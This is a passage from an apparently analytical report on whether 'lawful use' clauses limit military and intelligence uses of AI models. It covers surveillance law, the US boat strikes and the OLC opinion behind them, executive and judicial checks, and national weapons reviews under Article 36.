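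It is hard to find a step where the agency clearly breaks the law, because it paid for the records, intercepted nothing and took the names from public sources. The best legal objection is that the finished profile amounts to a search even if none of the individual records does. The Baltimore case supports this objection. Police photographed the city from aircraft, and although people appeared only as dots, the court held that the police needed a warrant because they could use the images to reconstruct people's movements. However, the flights were part of a police programme, whereas a broker collects data for many customers, and a judge could treat that difference as decisive.

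The Privacy Act of 1974 might rule out part of the profile. With some exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement, it bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, such as by worshipping or protesting. The agency could delete its records of the mosque and the protest but keep those of the clinic and the divorce.

OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had made clear in their talks that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. If the Pentagon counted these profiles as such surveillance, even a plain lawful-use clause would exclude them. But none of the laws described here defines "mass domestic surveillance", so the Pentagon could condemn it in general without counting the analysis of purchased records as an example.

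### Force outside armed conflict

International humanitarian law governs the use of force only in armed conflict. Outside it, human rights law generally lets a state kill someone only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. In a war, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter asleep in a barracks, but a police officer may not shoot a sleeping suspect. If a model correctly identifies a man as a member of an armed group, that finding could support a lawful strike in a war and an unlawful killing outside one.

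Governments and their critics disagree about which body of law applies. In September 2025 US forces began attacking boats they suspected of carrying drugs, and the Trump administration claimed that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said the strikes violated human rights law. The United States has also long maintained that the main treaty on civil and political rights does not bind it outside its territory. The UN committee that monitors the treaty rejects this position.

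A separate body of law governs whether a state may use force in another country. The UN Charter allows it in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a state may also consent to foreign forces operating on its territory. An attack on a barracks can comply with every rule of humanitarian law and still be part of an illegal war. The phrase "any lawful use" does not settle whether it covers using a model to translate intercepted radio messages in such a war. The question will rarely come up, since governments hardly ever concede that their wars are illegal.

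The law on peacetime cyber operations is even less settled. An agency might use a model to break into a foreign ministry's network and copy its files without using force in the legal sense. No treaty bans espionage in general. France holds that a cyber intrusion can violate a state's sovereignty, while Britain denies that sovereignty alone prohibits such intrusions.

### Silence, dispute and unreliability

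People who think the law alone should set the limits can reply that its general rules already cover new tools. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that humanitarian law applies to future weapons as well as past ones. The strength of this reply depends on why the law seems to leave a use open.

No treaty requires a person to choose each target, and no US statute generally stops agencies from buying data that they would need a warrant to demand. For weapons, the general rules of war prohibit much of what a specific ban would. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from farmers, for example, is already unlawful to use in a village full of both. But these rules would give little support for banning a weapon that could tell them apart well, so someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill needs a new rule.

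The reply is much weaker for purchased data. FISA and the Stored Communications Act apply to particular techniques and kinds of company, so an agency can avoid them by getting the same information another way.

Sometimes a rule plainly exists, but people disagree about what it requires. The Fourth Amendment's ban on "unreasonable searches" is general enough to cover AI profiles, and *Carpenter* showed that the Supreme Court will extend it to new technology. But the Court ruled in 2018, seven years after investigators had obtained the records in question. Until a court rejects an agency's reading of the law, the agency can keep acting on it.

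Lawyers also disagree about whether the rules on attack already require human control. Some argue that only a person can judge whether an attack is proportionate, because this means weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Others think a commander can make that judgement in advance by limiting the weapon to a small area and a short time. Directive 3000.09 fits the second view. If the first view is right, a lawful-use clause already rules out many autonomous attacks, but the Pentagon is unlikely to read the clause that way.

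Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, and a use can be legal even when the model does it badly. The general rules only partly address this problem. A commander who knew that a model labelled one school in five as a barracks, and who attacked based on that label alone, would violate the duty to verify targets. If the model mislabelled one school in 500, a violation would be much less clear, because the law sets no maximum error rate. An attack might be lawful if it resulted from an error that nobody could reasonably have detected.

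According to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The mistake alone does not make the strike unlawful.

Unreliable weapons also endanger an army's own troops, whom the law of war hardly protects from accidental fire by their own side. Gallego warned Hegseth about friendly fire, and about allies closing their bases to US forces after an accident. He also warned that an enemy might cause such an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. All of this could happen even if the Pentagon complied with the law of war. The testing requirements meant to prevent it are largely in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

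## Who decides whether a use is lawful

When the law on a military use is unclear, lawyers in the executive branch usually decide what it means, normally before any court or congressional committee has heard of the use.

### From the commander to the Justice Department

Suppose a US naval command wants a language model to help it find boats that smuggle drugs for a cartel. The model would read radar tracks, intercepted calls and informants' reports, then list the boats most likely to belong to the cartel. The commander would choose boats from the list and order drones to destroy them.

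The commander first checks whether her orders cover the operation, and asks a military lawyer, called a judge advocate, for advice. The lawyer would want to know whether the law allows attacks on these crews at all, and whether the model's list is reliable enough to act on. Judge advocates only advise, so the commander may reject the advice. A lawyer who thinks the commander is about to break the law can take the matter to a more senior lawyer at a higher headquarters.

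Harder questions go to the Pentagon's general counsel, a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The general counsel's view prevails over those of other Pentagon lawyers.

The last office in the chain is the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small Justice Department office that advises the president and the agencies on the attorney general's behalf. The Justice Department's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* describes OLC's core job as giving "controlling advice" on questions of law. A February 2025 executive order also made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees" and barred employees from presenting a contrary reading as the position of the United States without permission. The order does not expressly stop a judge advocate from telling her commander in private that OLC is wrong, but OLC's opinion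 would still govern how both do their jobs.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) can keep its opinions secret, and officials make many decisions without one. In *The Law Presidents Make*, Daphna Renan (2017) argued that the usual picture of OLC as a court-like body that issues formal written opinions fits only a brief period. Legal review has since become more informal, and lawyers conduct it with policymakers and political leaders. The Pentagon might therefore settle a question about an AI model in a meeting, without a written opinion that anyone could request later.

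An OLC opinion also protects the people who rely on it. John Rizzo, a former general counsel of the CIA, called this protection a "golden shield", the phrase used in the title of Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*. It is generally unfair, and probably unconstitutional, to prosecute someone for conduct that an authorised official told them was legal. Each administration also has reason to respect its predecessor's opinions, because it wants its successor to respect its own. President Obama's attorney general, Eric Holder, agreed that waterboarding was unlawful but promised not to prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith within OLC's advice.

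### The strikes on suspected drug boats

The Coast Guard has traditionally stopped suspected smugglers at sea, seized their drugs and detained the crews. In 2025 the Trump administration began killing them in military strikes instead. Engelmayer (2026), the federal judge in a lawsuit over the legal memo behind the strikes, recounted how they began in *Opinion & Order*. On 25 July 2025 President Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Hegseth ordered strikes on suspected drug boats, and the first took place in the Caribbean on 2 September.

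OLC issued its written opinion on 5 September, three days after the first strike. It may have given advice earlier, since the administration reportedly asked for an opinion in July. The strikes had killed 234 people by the end of September 2026, according to Klasfeld's *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (2026). They have continued since, and US Southern Command announced that a strike on 30 November had killed six more (Ceder, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, 2026).

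The administration told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" (a war between a state and an organised armed group) with cartels it did not name. It claimed that their drug trafficking amounted to an armed attack, that the United States was acting in self-defence, and that the smugglers were "unlawful combatants". *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report in the American Journal of International Law, found that international lawyers outside the administration had overwhelmingly rejected this position.

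Their main objection is that there is no armed conflict. A non-international armed conflict requires an organised armed group and fighting of some intensity, and the Pentagon's own law of war manual uses the same test. Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear* argues that the cartels have not been fighting the United States and that only one side has used military means. On this view, the strikes violated human rights law because nobody on the boats posed an imminent threat to life.

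The crews would probably be civilians even if there were a war. Just Security compares them with truck drivers. The enemy may attack a civilian who drives ammunition to a front-line firing position, because he is taking a direct part in the fighting. Driving ammunition from a factory to a port does not count as direct participation, and carrying cocaine to unknown future buyers is even further from any fighting. The Pentagon had earlier concluded that the drivers who took the Islamic State's oil to market were civilians.

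The government's answer seems to be that the drugs pay for the cartels' war. Two sources told The Intercept (2025) that OLC treats the cargo as a lawful target because it earns the cartels money. A heavily redacted memo on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which the Justice Department released in January 2026, partly shows how this reasoning extends to the crews. In it, as Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* points out, OLC wrote that civilians can lose their protection by "assisting in war-sustaining activities".

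The administration also compares the cartels to al-Qaeda, and it told the UN Security Council that the cartels have "extensive paramilitary capabilities". But al-Qaeda had attacked the United States, and Congress had authorised force against those responsible. On the public evidence, the outside lawyers have a much stronger argument, because the harm the administration relies on comes mainly from drugs that Americans buy.

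One incident would be hard to defend even under the government's theory. The first strike left two of the eleven people on the boat alive, and US forces killed them in a second strike. The law of war forbids attacking shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. According to one account, the two men were on board and in contact with other boats, but some members of Congress who watched the video described them as unarmed, without a radio, and waving from the wreckage.

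The administration also avoided the deadline in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which generally requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. As the deadline approached, the administration told Congress that the strikes were not hostilities, although it was still claiming to be in an armed conflict. The two positions are consistent if "hostilities" covers only fighting that puts US troops in danger, which is close to what the Obama administration argued about Libya in 2011. On that reading, the deadline would rarely apply to a campaign fought with drones.

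### What the public knows of the legal opinion

The administration let members of Congress and their staff read the OLC opinion in mid-November 2025, but the public still cannot read it. One senator said the opinion "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the opinion's release. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the opinion was confidential advice for the president's decision and not the "working law" of an agency. In September 2026 Engelmayer ruled that the Pentagon had treated it as the law governing the strikes, and an agency may not withhold such "secret law" by calling it legal advice.

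The ruling did not release the opinion, because a separate privilege for advice to the president might still cover it. Engelmayer ordered the government to list, for the court alone, everyone who had seen the opinion, so that he could determine whether the government had given up that privilege by circulating the opinion too widely. The government asked the court to withdraw the order. Engelmayer refused in October, calling its arguments "baseless", and the two sides were still fighting over the opinion in late November.

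In the naval example, an opinion like this would settle the judge advocate's first question in advance, so she could not reopen whether there is a war or whether the crews are targets. She could still object that the model's list was unreliable, but her superiors would also decide how much certainty the law required. Hegseth's August order reportedly did not require forces to identify anyone on a boat before attacking it. Pentagon officials told Congress that they only had to show a connection to a designated group, even one "three hops away from a known member".

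If each person has 50 contacts and none of them overlap, 125,000 people are three hops from one cartel member. A model with access to phone records could find connections like these for many fishermen, but even a perfectly accurate list of them would be weak evidence of who was smuggling drugs.

### Changes to the military's legal staff

In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the judge advocates general of the Army and the Air Force, the most senior uniformed lawyers in those services. He told reporters he wanted lawyers who would give sound constitutional advice and not be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independent advice of these lawyers, but it does not stop the administration from replacing them.

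The dismissals risk discouraging other lawyers from objecting, though a lawyer can be too cautious, and a defence secretary may reasonably want advisers who help commanders do what the law allows. They came six months before the boat strikes, so they do not show that anyone lost a job for opposing the strikes. But the American Journal of International Law report cites accounts that officials "steamrolled or sidestepped" lawyers who questioned the strikes. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led the command carrying them out, announced his resignation in October 2025 after only a year in the post. Unnamed officials said he had raised concerns about the mission, but the Pentagon denied this.

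US newspapers reported in March 2025 that the Pentagon also planned to close offices that help commanders prevent and investigate civilian deaths, including the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had established by law. Hegseth's general argument for loosening such restraints is that the military should concentrate on "lethality" and that overbearing rules hold troops back.

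In August 2026, the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties claimed that the boat strikes had killed no civilians. Government officials quoted in Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026) called the report "sickening" and a "joke". The Pentagon could presumably reach zero by not counting the crews as civilians. If it did, the disputed legal theory also shaped the figures that Congress and the public would use to judge the strikes.

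### What later checks can do

Inspectors general investigate their own departments. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents, interview witnesses and report to Congress, but cannot halt an operation. The secretary of defense can block an investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must then be notified. Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. The reports also take time. US forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the first quarterly report on that war, the Department of War Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), covers the period up to 30 June.

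Congress has more power. Its committees can summon officials and demand documents, and Congress as a whole can forbid an operation or refuse to pay for it. The Senate Armed Services Committee received a classified briefing on the boat strikes on 1 October 2025, but days later the Senate voted 48–51 against a resolution to end them. Melissa Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that a united Congress could still end them through the annual defence bill. The president could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

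Courts-martial can punish service members who commit crimes, including those who carry out a plainly illegal order, such as one to murder a civilian. For murders committed since late December 2023, independent military prosecutors, rather than commanders, decide whether a case goes to trial. But an OLC opinion that the order was lawful would give the accused a strong defence. Military law also presumes that orders are lawful, so a drone operator who refused to fire could face a court-martial herself, and her defence would depend on the judge disagreeing with OLC.

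Civilian courts are independent of the president, but many cases never reach a ruling on whether the government broke the law. Plaintiffs need standing, which means showing that the government's conduct harmed them personally. People under secret surveillance can seldom show this. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government would intercept their messages. When plaintiffs establish standing, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege and argue that the case cannot continue without exposing classified information. The ACLU and CDT describe this as the government's regular strategy in surveillance cases.

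Families of people killed in a strike have a much clearer injury, and two families from Trinidad and Tobago have sued over the boat strikes. But judges are reluctant to second-guess military decisions. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to decide whether the government had wrongly bombed a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998, leaving that judgement to the elected branches.

A supplier might never learn of a forbidden use, and if it did and sued, it could meet the same reluctance from judges. When Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" designation while the case continued, the judges declined, writing that they "do not lightly override the Department's judgments" on national security (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*). They had not yet decided the case itself, and they called Anthropic's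 challenges "substantial".

### A limit interpreted by the party it binds

Critics of lawful-use clauses object that the government both promises to obey the law and decides what the law means. The ACLU and CDT cite the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. The government secretly interpreted this to cover records of nearly every phone call to, from or within the United States, because a few of them might turn out to be useful. It collected these records for nearly a decade.

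Judges on the secret surveillance court had approved the phone programme after hearing only the government's side. After Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, opponents could argue against it in open court, and a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act did not authorise it.

The boat strikes support the objection more strongly, because the administration has kept acting for over a year on a reading of the law that almost no outside expert accepts. They are also unusual. Most military uses of a language model, such as translating a captured manual, raise no serious legal question. The objection applies to the few uses where the government badly wants to act and the law is vague or inconvenient, but a contractual limit would most need to prevent those uses.

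People who would leave the limits to the law, often because they think elected officials should set them, reply that the executive does not simply approve whatever it wants. Its lawyers have professional duties and sometimes refuse their approval. In March 2004 the head of OLC and the acting attorney general would not certify part of the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programme. President George W. Bush renewed it without their certification, then agreed to change it when they and the director of the FBI prepared to resign. Lawyers are the most valuable check on this list because they can object before a use begins. In this case, though, the programme had already run for more than two years on earlier OLC advice, and the objectors had to be willing to lose their jobs.

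Criminal liability can also deter people in advance if they expect to be prosecuted. Three officials told The Intercept that OLC's opinion on the boat strikes was meant to remove the fear of prosecution for everyone in the chain of command. Executive Functions says the next Democratic administration might prosecute despite the opinion, by ignoring the custom of respecting earlier ones, but it also says to expect Trump to pardon large numbers of officials before leaving office. Those pardons would not bind a foreign court.

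Voters can usually respond only after the harm is done. A president who expects them to object may hold back, but Trump cannot constitutionally win another term, and voters cannot object to a use of AI that the government keeps secret. The boat strikes at least left wreckage and grieving families, and the administration posted videos of the strikes. If an intelligence agency used a model to profile millions of Americans, there might be no public evidence of it.

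## How states review new weapons

Military lawyers mostly judge particular operations, often with little time. A weapons review happens earlier, before a new weapon reaches the troops. The government checks whether troops could use the weapon lawfully and, if necessary, sets rules for its use. The reviewers have time to order tests, and they can reject the weapon before any operation depends on it.

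At the talks in the 1970s that produced Additional Protocol I, some governments proposed a committee of 31 states that could recommend bans or restrictions on particular weapons by majority vote (Dienelt, *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament*, 2018). Opponents objected that such proposals could imply disarmament, which lay outside the scope of the talks. The committee won too little support. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, Lieber Institute, 2025) describes Article 36, under which each state reviews its own weapons, as the alternative that states accepted.

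### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review a new weapon begins when a state starts to study it and continues through development, acquisition and adoption. For Buchan, "study" includes research that a state pays a company or university to do. A review at this stage can be brief, because there may be little more than a design to look at, but it should become more thorough once development begins. If a state is studying surveillance software for its police, the duty starts when it decides that the software has a military use.

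Acquisition includes buying a finished product. Lawand (2006) explains in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, a handbook from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, that the buyer must review the weapon itself and cannot simply accept the legal view of the manufacturer or another government. A weapon also counts as new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, so an army buying its first howitzers has to review them even if they are 30 years old. Adoption is the weapon's entry into service. A review at that point may be short if earlier ones found no problem.

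Reviewers deciding whether the law would prohibit a weapon "in some or all circumstances" consider its normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. A reviewer assessing a mortar can ignore the possibility that a crew will deliberately shell a hospital. But if the army plans to use the mortar in towns, the reviewer must consider whether it is accurate enough for use there.

Reviewers apply Additional Protocol I and "any other rule of international law" that binds their state. Such rules can include human rights law, environmental law and treaties on particular weapons. Two states can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. The Netherlands has joined the Ottawa treaty, so a Dutch reviewer would have to reject an anti-personnel mine that a US reviewer might approve.

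Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review or how. Dienelt calls the review an obligation of conduct rather than result. The state must determine whether the weapon is lawful, but the article does not specify what the state should do once it has decided.

### Who has to review

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Additional Protocol I, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Any duty on these four states to review their weapons would have to come from a source other than the Protocol.

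A duty to review new weapons might come from custom. The argument is that so many states have accepted Article 36 that their acceptance is evidence of a general rule. The idea is also old. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles, governments promised to reach an understanding about future improvements in weapons.

Buchan points out two weaknesses in the argument. First, researchers know of fewer than 20 countries that conduct reviews. Second, when lawyers infer a custom from a widely ratified treaty, they must give particular weight to what states outside the treaty do. Only two of those states, the United States and Israel, are known to review weapons, and neither has recognised a customary duty to do so.

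According to Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review*, Israel first explained its approach publicly in 2016. It called reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not call them obligatory.

A better argument starts from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which the United States and Israel have joined. Common Article 1, which opens all four conventions, obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for their rules. The ICRC maintains that this includes a duty to review new weapons. Buchan agrees, reasoning that a government that must keep its troops within the law has to keep unlawful weapons away from them. Lawand wrote more cautiously that the duty "arguably" applies to all states. Sanders and Copeland treat it as settled in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020).

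Even if this argument succeeds, the duty it creates is narrower than the one in Article 36. Buchan thinks it would require a review only before a weapon reaches the battlefield, and only against humanitarian law. A state outside the Protocol could spend ten years developing a weapon before reviewing its legality, and could leave human rights law out of the review.

The United States has required reviews since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a collection of governments' own accounts, includes the Pentagon's description of its system. Pentagon policy forbids acquiring a weapon until it has met the relevant legal requirements, but the Pentagon can change that policy. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute, could in principle waive a review, though using a weapon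 that the law of war prohibits would still be unlawful.

### From the request to the evidence

An army wants to buy an anti-tank missile from a foreign manufacturer. A soldier picks out a tank on a screen and fires, and a heat sensor in the missile's nose then keeps it on course as the tank moves. (The missile and its test results are invented, but the steps follow Lawand's guide.)

The army's procurement office requests a review while it is still comparing products. Lawand advises buyers to finish the review before they sign a purchase agreement. States that build their own weapons should review the concept first, then the prototypes, and finish before they sign a production contract. Otherwise an army may spend years and a lot of money on a weapon it cannot legally use.

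Reviewers have to consider the sensor along with the missile. The Netherlands and Switzerland took this position in a 2017 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which Buchan quotes. If reviewers examined only the warhead, they would know what the missile does to whatever it hits, but not how often it hits the right target.

Lawyers cannot judge this alone, so Lawand recommends involving engineers, doctors, environmental experts and military officers. The engineers look at the missile's accuracy, the area its blast covers, and how many warheads fail to explode and stay dangerous on the ground. The doctors estimate what wounds it will cause, how many victims will die, and whether a field hospital could treat the rest. The environmental experts assess what damage it would do to the environment and how long the damage would last.

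The manufacturer supplies most of the data. It reports that the sensor stayed on the right vehicle in 99 of 100 trials. The reviewers notice that every trial took place in open desert and order another 100 on a street where buses and lorries are parked near the tank. In 18 of these, the sensor switches to the wrong vehicle, usually a bus with a hot engine.

Faults matter less to the lawyers when they endanger only the soldiers firing the weapon, as when one missile in 20 never leaves its launcher. The Netherlands told Boulanin and Verbruggen that its legal reviews do not usually consider reliability, because procurement staff already do. Lawand includes the reliability of the targeting mechanism in legal reviews. Her approach is clearly safer for faults that can send a missile into a bus, since procurement staff might accept a failure rate that suits the army without considering who would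 be hit.

The Pentagon also tests its weapons, mainly because it considers testing prudent. It told Boulanin and Verbruggen that it does not generally do so out of a sense of international legal obligation. On that view, testing less would not in itself break international law, though it would give the reviewing lawyer less information.

### The legal tests

Reviewers start with bans on particular weapons. No treaty prohibits guided missiles, but reviewers still have to check this one's warhead. If it injured people mainly with plastic fragments that X-rays cannot detect, it would violate a 1980 protocol. If it scattered dozens of small bombs, it might violate the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, provided the state has joined it. This missile has a single warhead in a steel case, so it passes.

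The reviewers then apply the general rules, including the ban on unnecessary suffering, which protects combatants rather than civilians. They weigh the injuries a weapon causes against its military purpose. The missile's blast and fragments would cause terrible wounds, but doctors know how to treat them, and a weaker warhead might not stop a tank. If the manufacturer had put barbs on the fragments to make surgery harder, the missile would fail this test, because the barbs would add suffering without helping to destroy tanks.

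A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot aim it at a specific military target, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The missile is not indiscriminate by nature, because it nearly always hits the chosen tank in open country. The results from the street show that using it there could kill many civilians, but they do not make the missile unlawful in itself.

Additional Protocol I also prohibits weapons that can be expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". The damage from one small warhead falls far below this threshold. According to an ICRC study that Lawand cites, the United States appears to reject the rule as customary international law.

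Pentagon lawyers generally ask whether a weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited class. None of these questions concerns the environment. If the weapon passes, the lawyers check for legal restrictions specific to its type. The Pentagon told Boulanin and Verbruggen that problems with targeting do not usually determine whether a weapon is lawful, because those problems depend on the facts of an operation.

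Lawand accepts that commanders apply rules such as proportionality case by case, but she wants reviewers to ask in advance whether troops could follow those rules where they are likely to use the weapon. A Pentagon lawyer might approve the missile on its results in open country and leave commanders to judge its use in the street, perhaps advising extra training. A reviewer who followed Lawand's guide would assess its use in the street before the army bought it.

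For weapons that no existing rule covers, Lawand adds a test based on the Martens clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Lawand thinks a weapon could fail a review on this ground alone. Buchan disagrees, arguing that states in practice use the clause only to interpret other rules, and the US government denies that it prohibits any particular weapon. The clause isn't needed to review an anti-tank missile, but it could matter a great deal for an autonomous weapon that can tell soldiers from civilians, because people who find killing by machine abhorrent could argue that public conscience forbids it.

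Some reviewers also consider how the law is likely to change. Britain's military manual tells reviewers to do this, while Belgium's reviewers apply only current law. A state that bought cluster bombs in 2007 and joined the convention banning them a year later would have wasted its money. Buchan regards looking ahead as a sensible way to save money, but not as a requirement of Article 36.

### Approval, conditions or refusal

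Reviewers can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. They would probably approve this missile on the condition that soldiers fire it near civilian vehicles only if the operator can watch the camera picture until impact and steer the missile away from a bus. Soldiers could still fire it normally in open country. The army would write the condition into its operating procedures and train soldiers to follow it. The reviewers could instead require the manufacturer to improve the sensor before they approve the missile.

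Reviewers often attach conditions when they approve a weapon. By 2017 the Dutch reviewers had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. Germany told Boulanin and Verbruggen that legal grounds alone can settle a review in only a small number of cases, such as when a weapon falls under an absolute ban. Australia's April 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, provides wording for a weapon that is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Much of a review's practical value therefore lies in the instructions that come with an approval.

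Reviewers may object more often than the number of formal refusals suggests. The Dutch reviewers warn the requesting service early if a weapon is likely to fail review, so that the service can withdraw the request or propose something else. When a weapon does not meet legal requirements, Sweden's reviewers are supposed to encourage changes to its design or limits on its use.

Article 36 does not expressly require a state to abandon a weapon that fails its legal review. Lawand argues that the state must still abandon it, because buying a weapon that its own reviewers consider prohibited would be very hard to justify. Goussac and Liivoja likewise think that a finding of illegality should override any advice in favour of using the weapon. If the reviewers find the weapon lawful, the government can still reject it because it is too expensive or because ministers find it unethical.

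The review works well for the missile because a few hundred trials can reveal most of what the reviewers need to know. The missile is built for one task, every copy has the same sensor, and the army can describe where it expects to fight. The trials exposed a danger that did not appear in the manufacturer's figures, and the reviewers addressed it with an instruction that a soldier can follow under fire. They could not decide in advance whether a commander should fire at a particular tank beside a full bus. The commander still has to judge that, but she would know how often the sensor had picked the bus in the trials.

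### Six national systems

The details for five of the six countries in the table come from accounts that Boulanin and Verbruggen published in December 2017, and some may have changed since. Their collection does not include Australia, so its entry is based on internal rules that the Australian Department of Defence released under freedom of information law and on the department's newer guide.

| Country | Who reviews | When | Effect of the result |
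|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An authorised lawyer, usually in the service acquiring the weapon | At any stage before acquisition | No acquisition until the weapon meets the legal requirements |
| United Kingdom | A team of military lawyers from the army, navy and air force | Varies, and can last as long as the weapon's development | Formal legal advice |
| Australia | Defence legal officers | Lawyers involved at every formal decision point | No entry into service without a review |
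| Sweden | An independent delegation chosen by the government | On request, preferably early | Advisory, with an appeal to the government |
| Netherlands | A standing commission, with a working group | When a service asks for a new weapon | The defence minister decides, and the decision binds the armed forces |
| Switzerland | The defence ministry's Law of Armed Conflict Section | Throughout procurement, from the first specifications | No purchase without confirmation that the weapon is lawful |

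Standing committees make it harder to leave out the people who understand the weapon. Sweden's delegation, which conducts only two or three reviews a year, includes doctors and weapons engineers as well as lawyers. Britain gets some of the same benefit without a committee, because the experts its lawyers consult must confirm that the information in a review is correct before the lawyers sign it. Another lawyer then checks the advice.

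Switzerland's system has the clearest timetable. Its lawyers start when officials draft the specifications, can look again once officials have chosen a particular weapon, and must confirm that the weapon is lawful before the final decision to buy. The Pentagon leaves the timing to each military service. Britain and the Netherlands can speed up a review for urgent military needs. The Pentagon has no fast-track review, and a weapon it buys through an accelerated programme still needs an ordinary review.

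A weapons review can be binding without being independent. The Dutch minister's decision binds every soldier, but the chief of defence, who leads the forces asking for the weapon, chairs the commission that advises the minister. Sweden's delegation is outside the military and has a status like that of a government authority, but it can only advise. A strong check would be as independent as Sweden's delegation and as binding as the Dutch decision, and none of these six governments clearly has one.

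US lawyers who review weapons have less power than the table suggests. They generally cannot attach conditions to a weapon's use on their own, because other officials write the rules of engagement and operating procedures. The Pentagon's general counsel can also overrule their reading of the law.

Methods of warfare get less attention than weapons. Pentagon policy does not specifically require a review of new methods, although the department's lawyers may advise on them. The Dutch commission had conducted only one such review by 2017. It leaves tactics in a particular operation to the lawyers deployed with the troops, and lasting changes in doctrine go through a separate process that includes legal advice.

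Australia has gone furthest in adapting its written procedure to new technology. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, Damian Copeland describes the three parts of Australia's revised guide. The first defines terms and assigns responsibilities, and the second takes legal officers through the traditional steps. For emerging technology, including autonomous weapons, the third adds an analysis of which of the system's functions the law regulates.

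Outsiders can seldom check these reviews. Parties to Additional Protocol I may have to explain their procedures to one another, but they need not publish what their reviewers find. Sweden lets people request unclassified decisions, while the Pentagon classifies its review records. In 2017 the Netherlands told Boulanin and Verbruggen that only government employees who needed to see its reviews could read them, but in 2019 it called for greater openness about the outcomes of reviews.

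## Where weapons reviews have fallen short

Most of the states that Article 36 binds have given no public sign that they review their weapons. In 2026 Buchan still used the figure of fewer than 20 reviewing states, which comes from a July 2019 article on an Australian think tank's website. Jevglevskaja made a more careful count around 2021 and found at least 20. No newer list seems to have appeared.

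### How researchers count

Nobody keeps a register of weapons reviews, and a state that conducts them does not have to announce it. Researchers therefore count the states that have said they conduct reviews. Jevglevskaja's count of 20 states drew on several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | States | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation to the ICRC by 2006 | Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | 9 |
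| Jevglevskaja's interviews with the officials responsible | Austria, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland | 13 |
| Statements during talks on unexploded munitions | Argentina, Denmark, Mexico | 16 |
| Statements during UN talks on autonomous weapons | Finland, Israel, Italy, Russia | 20 |

The interviews are much better evidence than some of the statements. Russia, for example, is on the list because it said at the UN talks in 2019 that it complied with Article 36. A government could say this whether it has a team of trained reviewers or only a sentence in a position paper. The count could also be too low, since a state might review its weapons without telling anyone.

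The United States and Israel are on the list but are not parties to Additional Protocol I. The other 18 states on the list make up about one in ten of the 174 that the Protocol then bound.

The gap looks smaller when counted in weapons instead of states, because the 20 states on the list include many of the largest arms producers. China is an important exception. It is bound by Article 36 but is not on the list, and it has doubted that reviews are much use for autonomous weapons. India, which is not a party to the Protocol, has been sceptical of reviews in general.

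Many other states may simply rely on reviews by the countries that sell them weapons. Lawand's guide tells buyers not to do this. A party to the Protocol that relied on a Pentagon review, for example, might never check the weapon against the rule on environmental damage.

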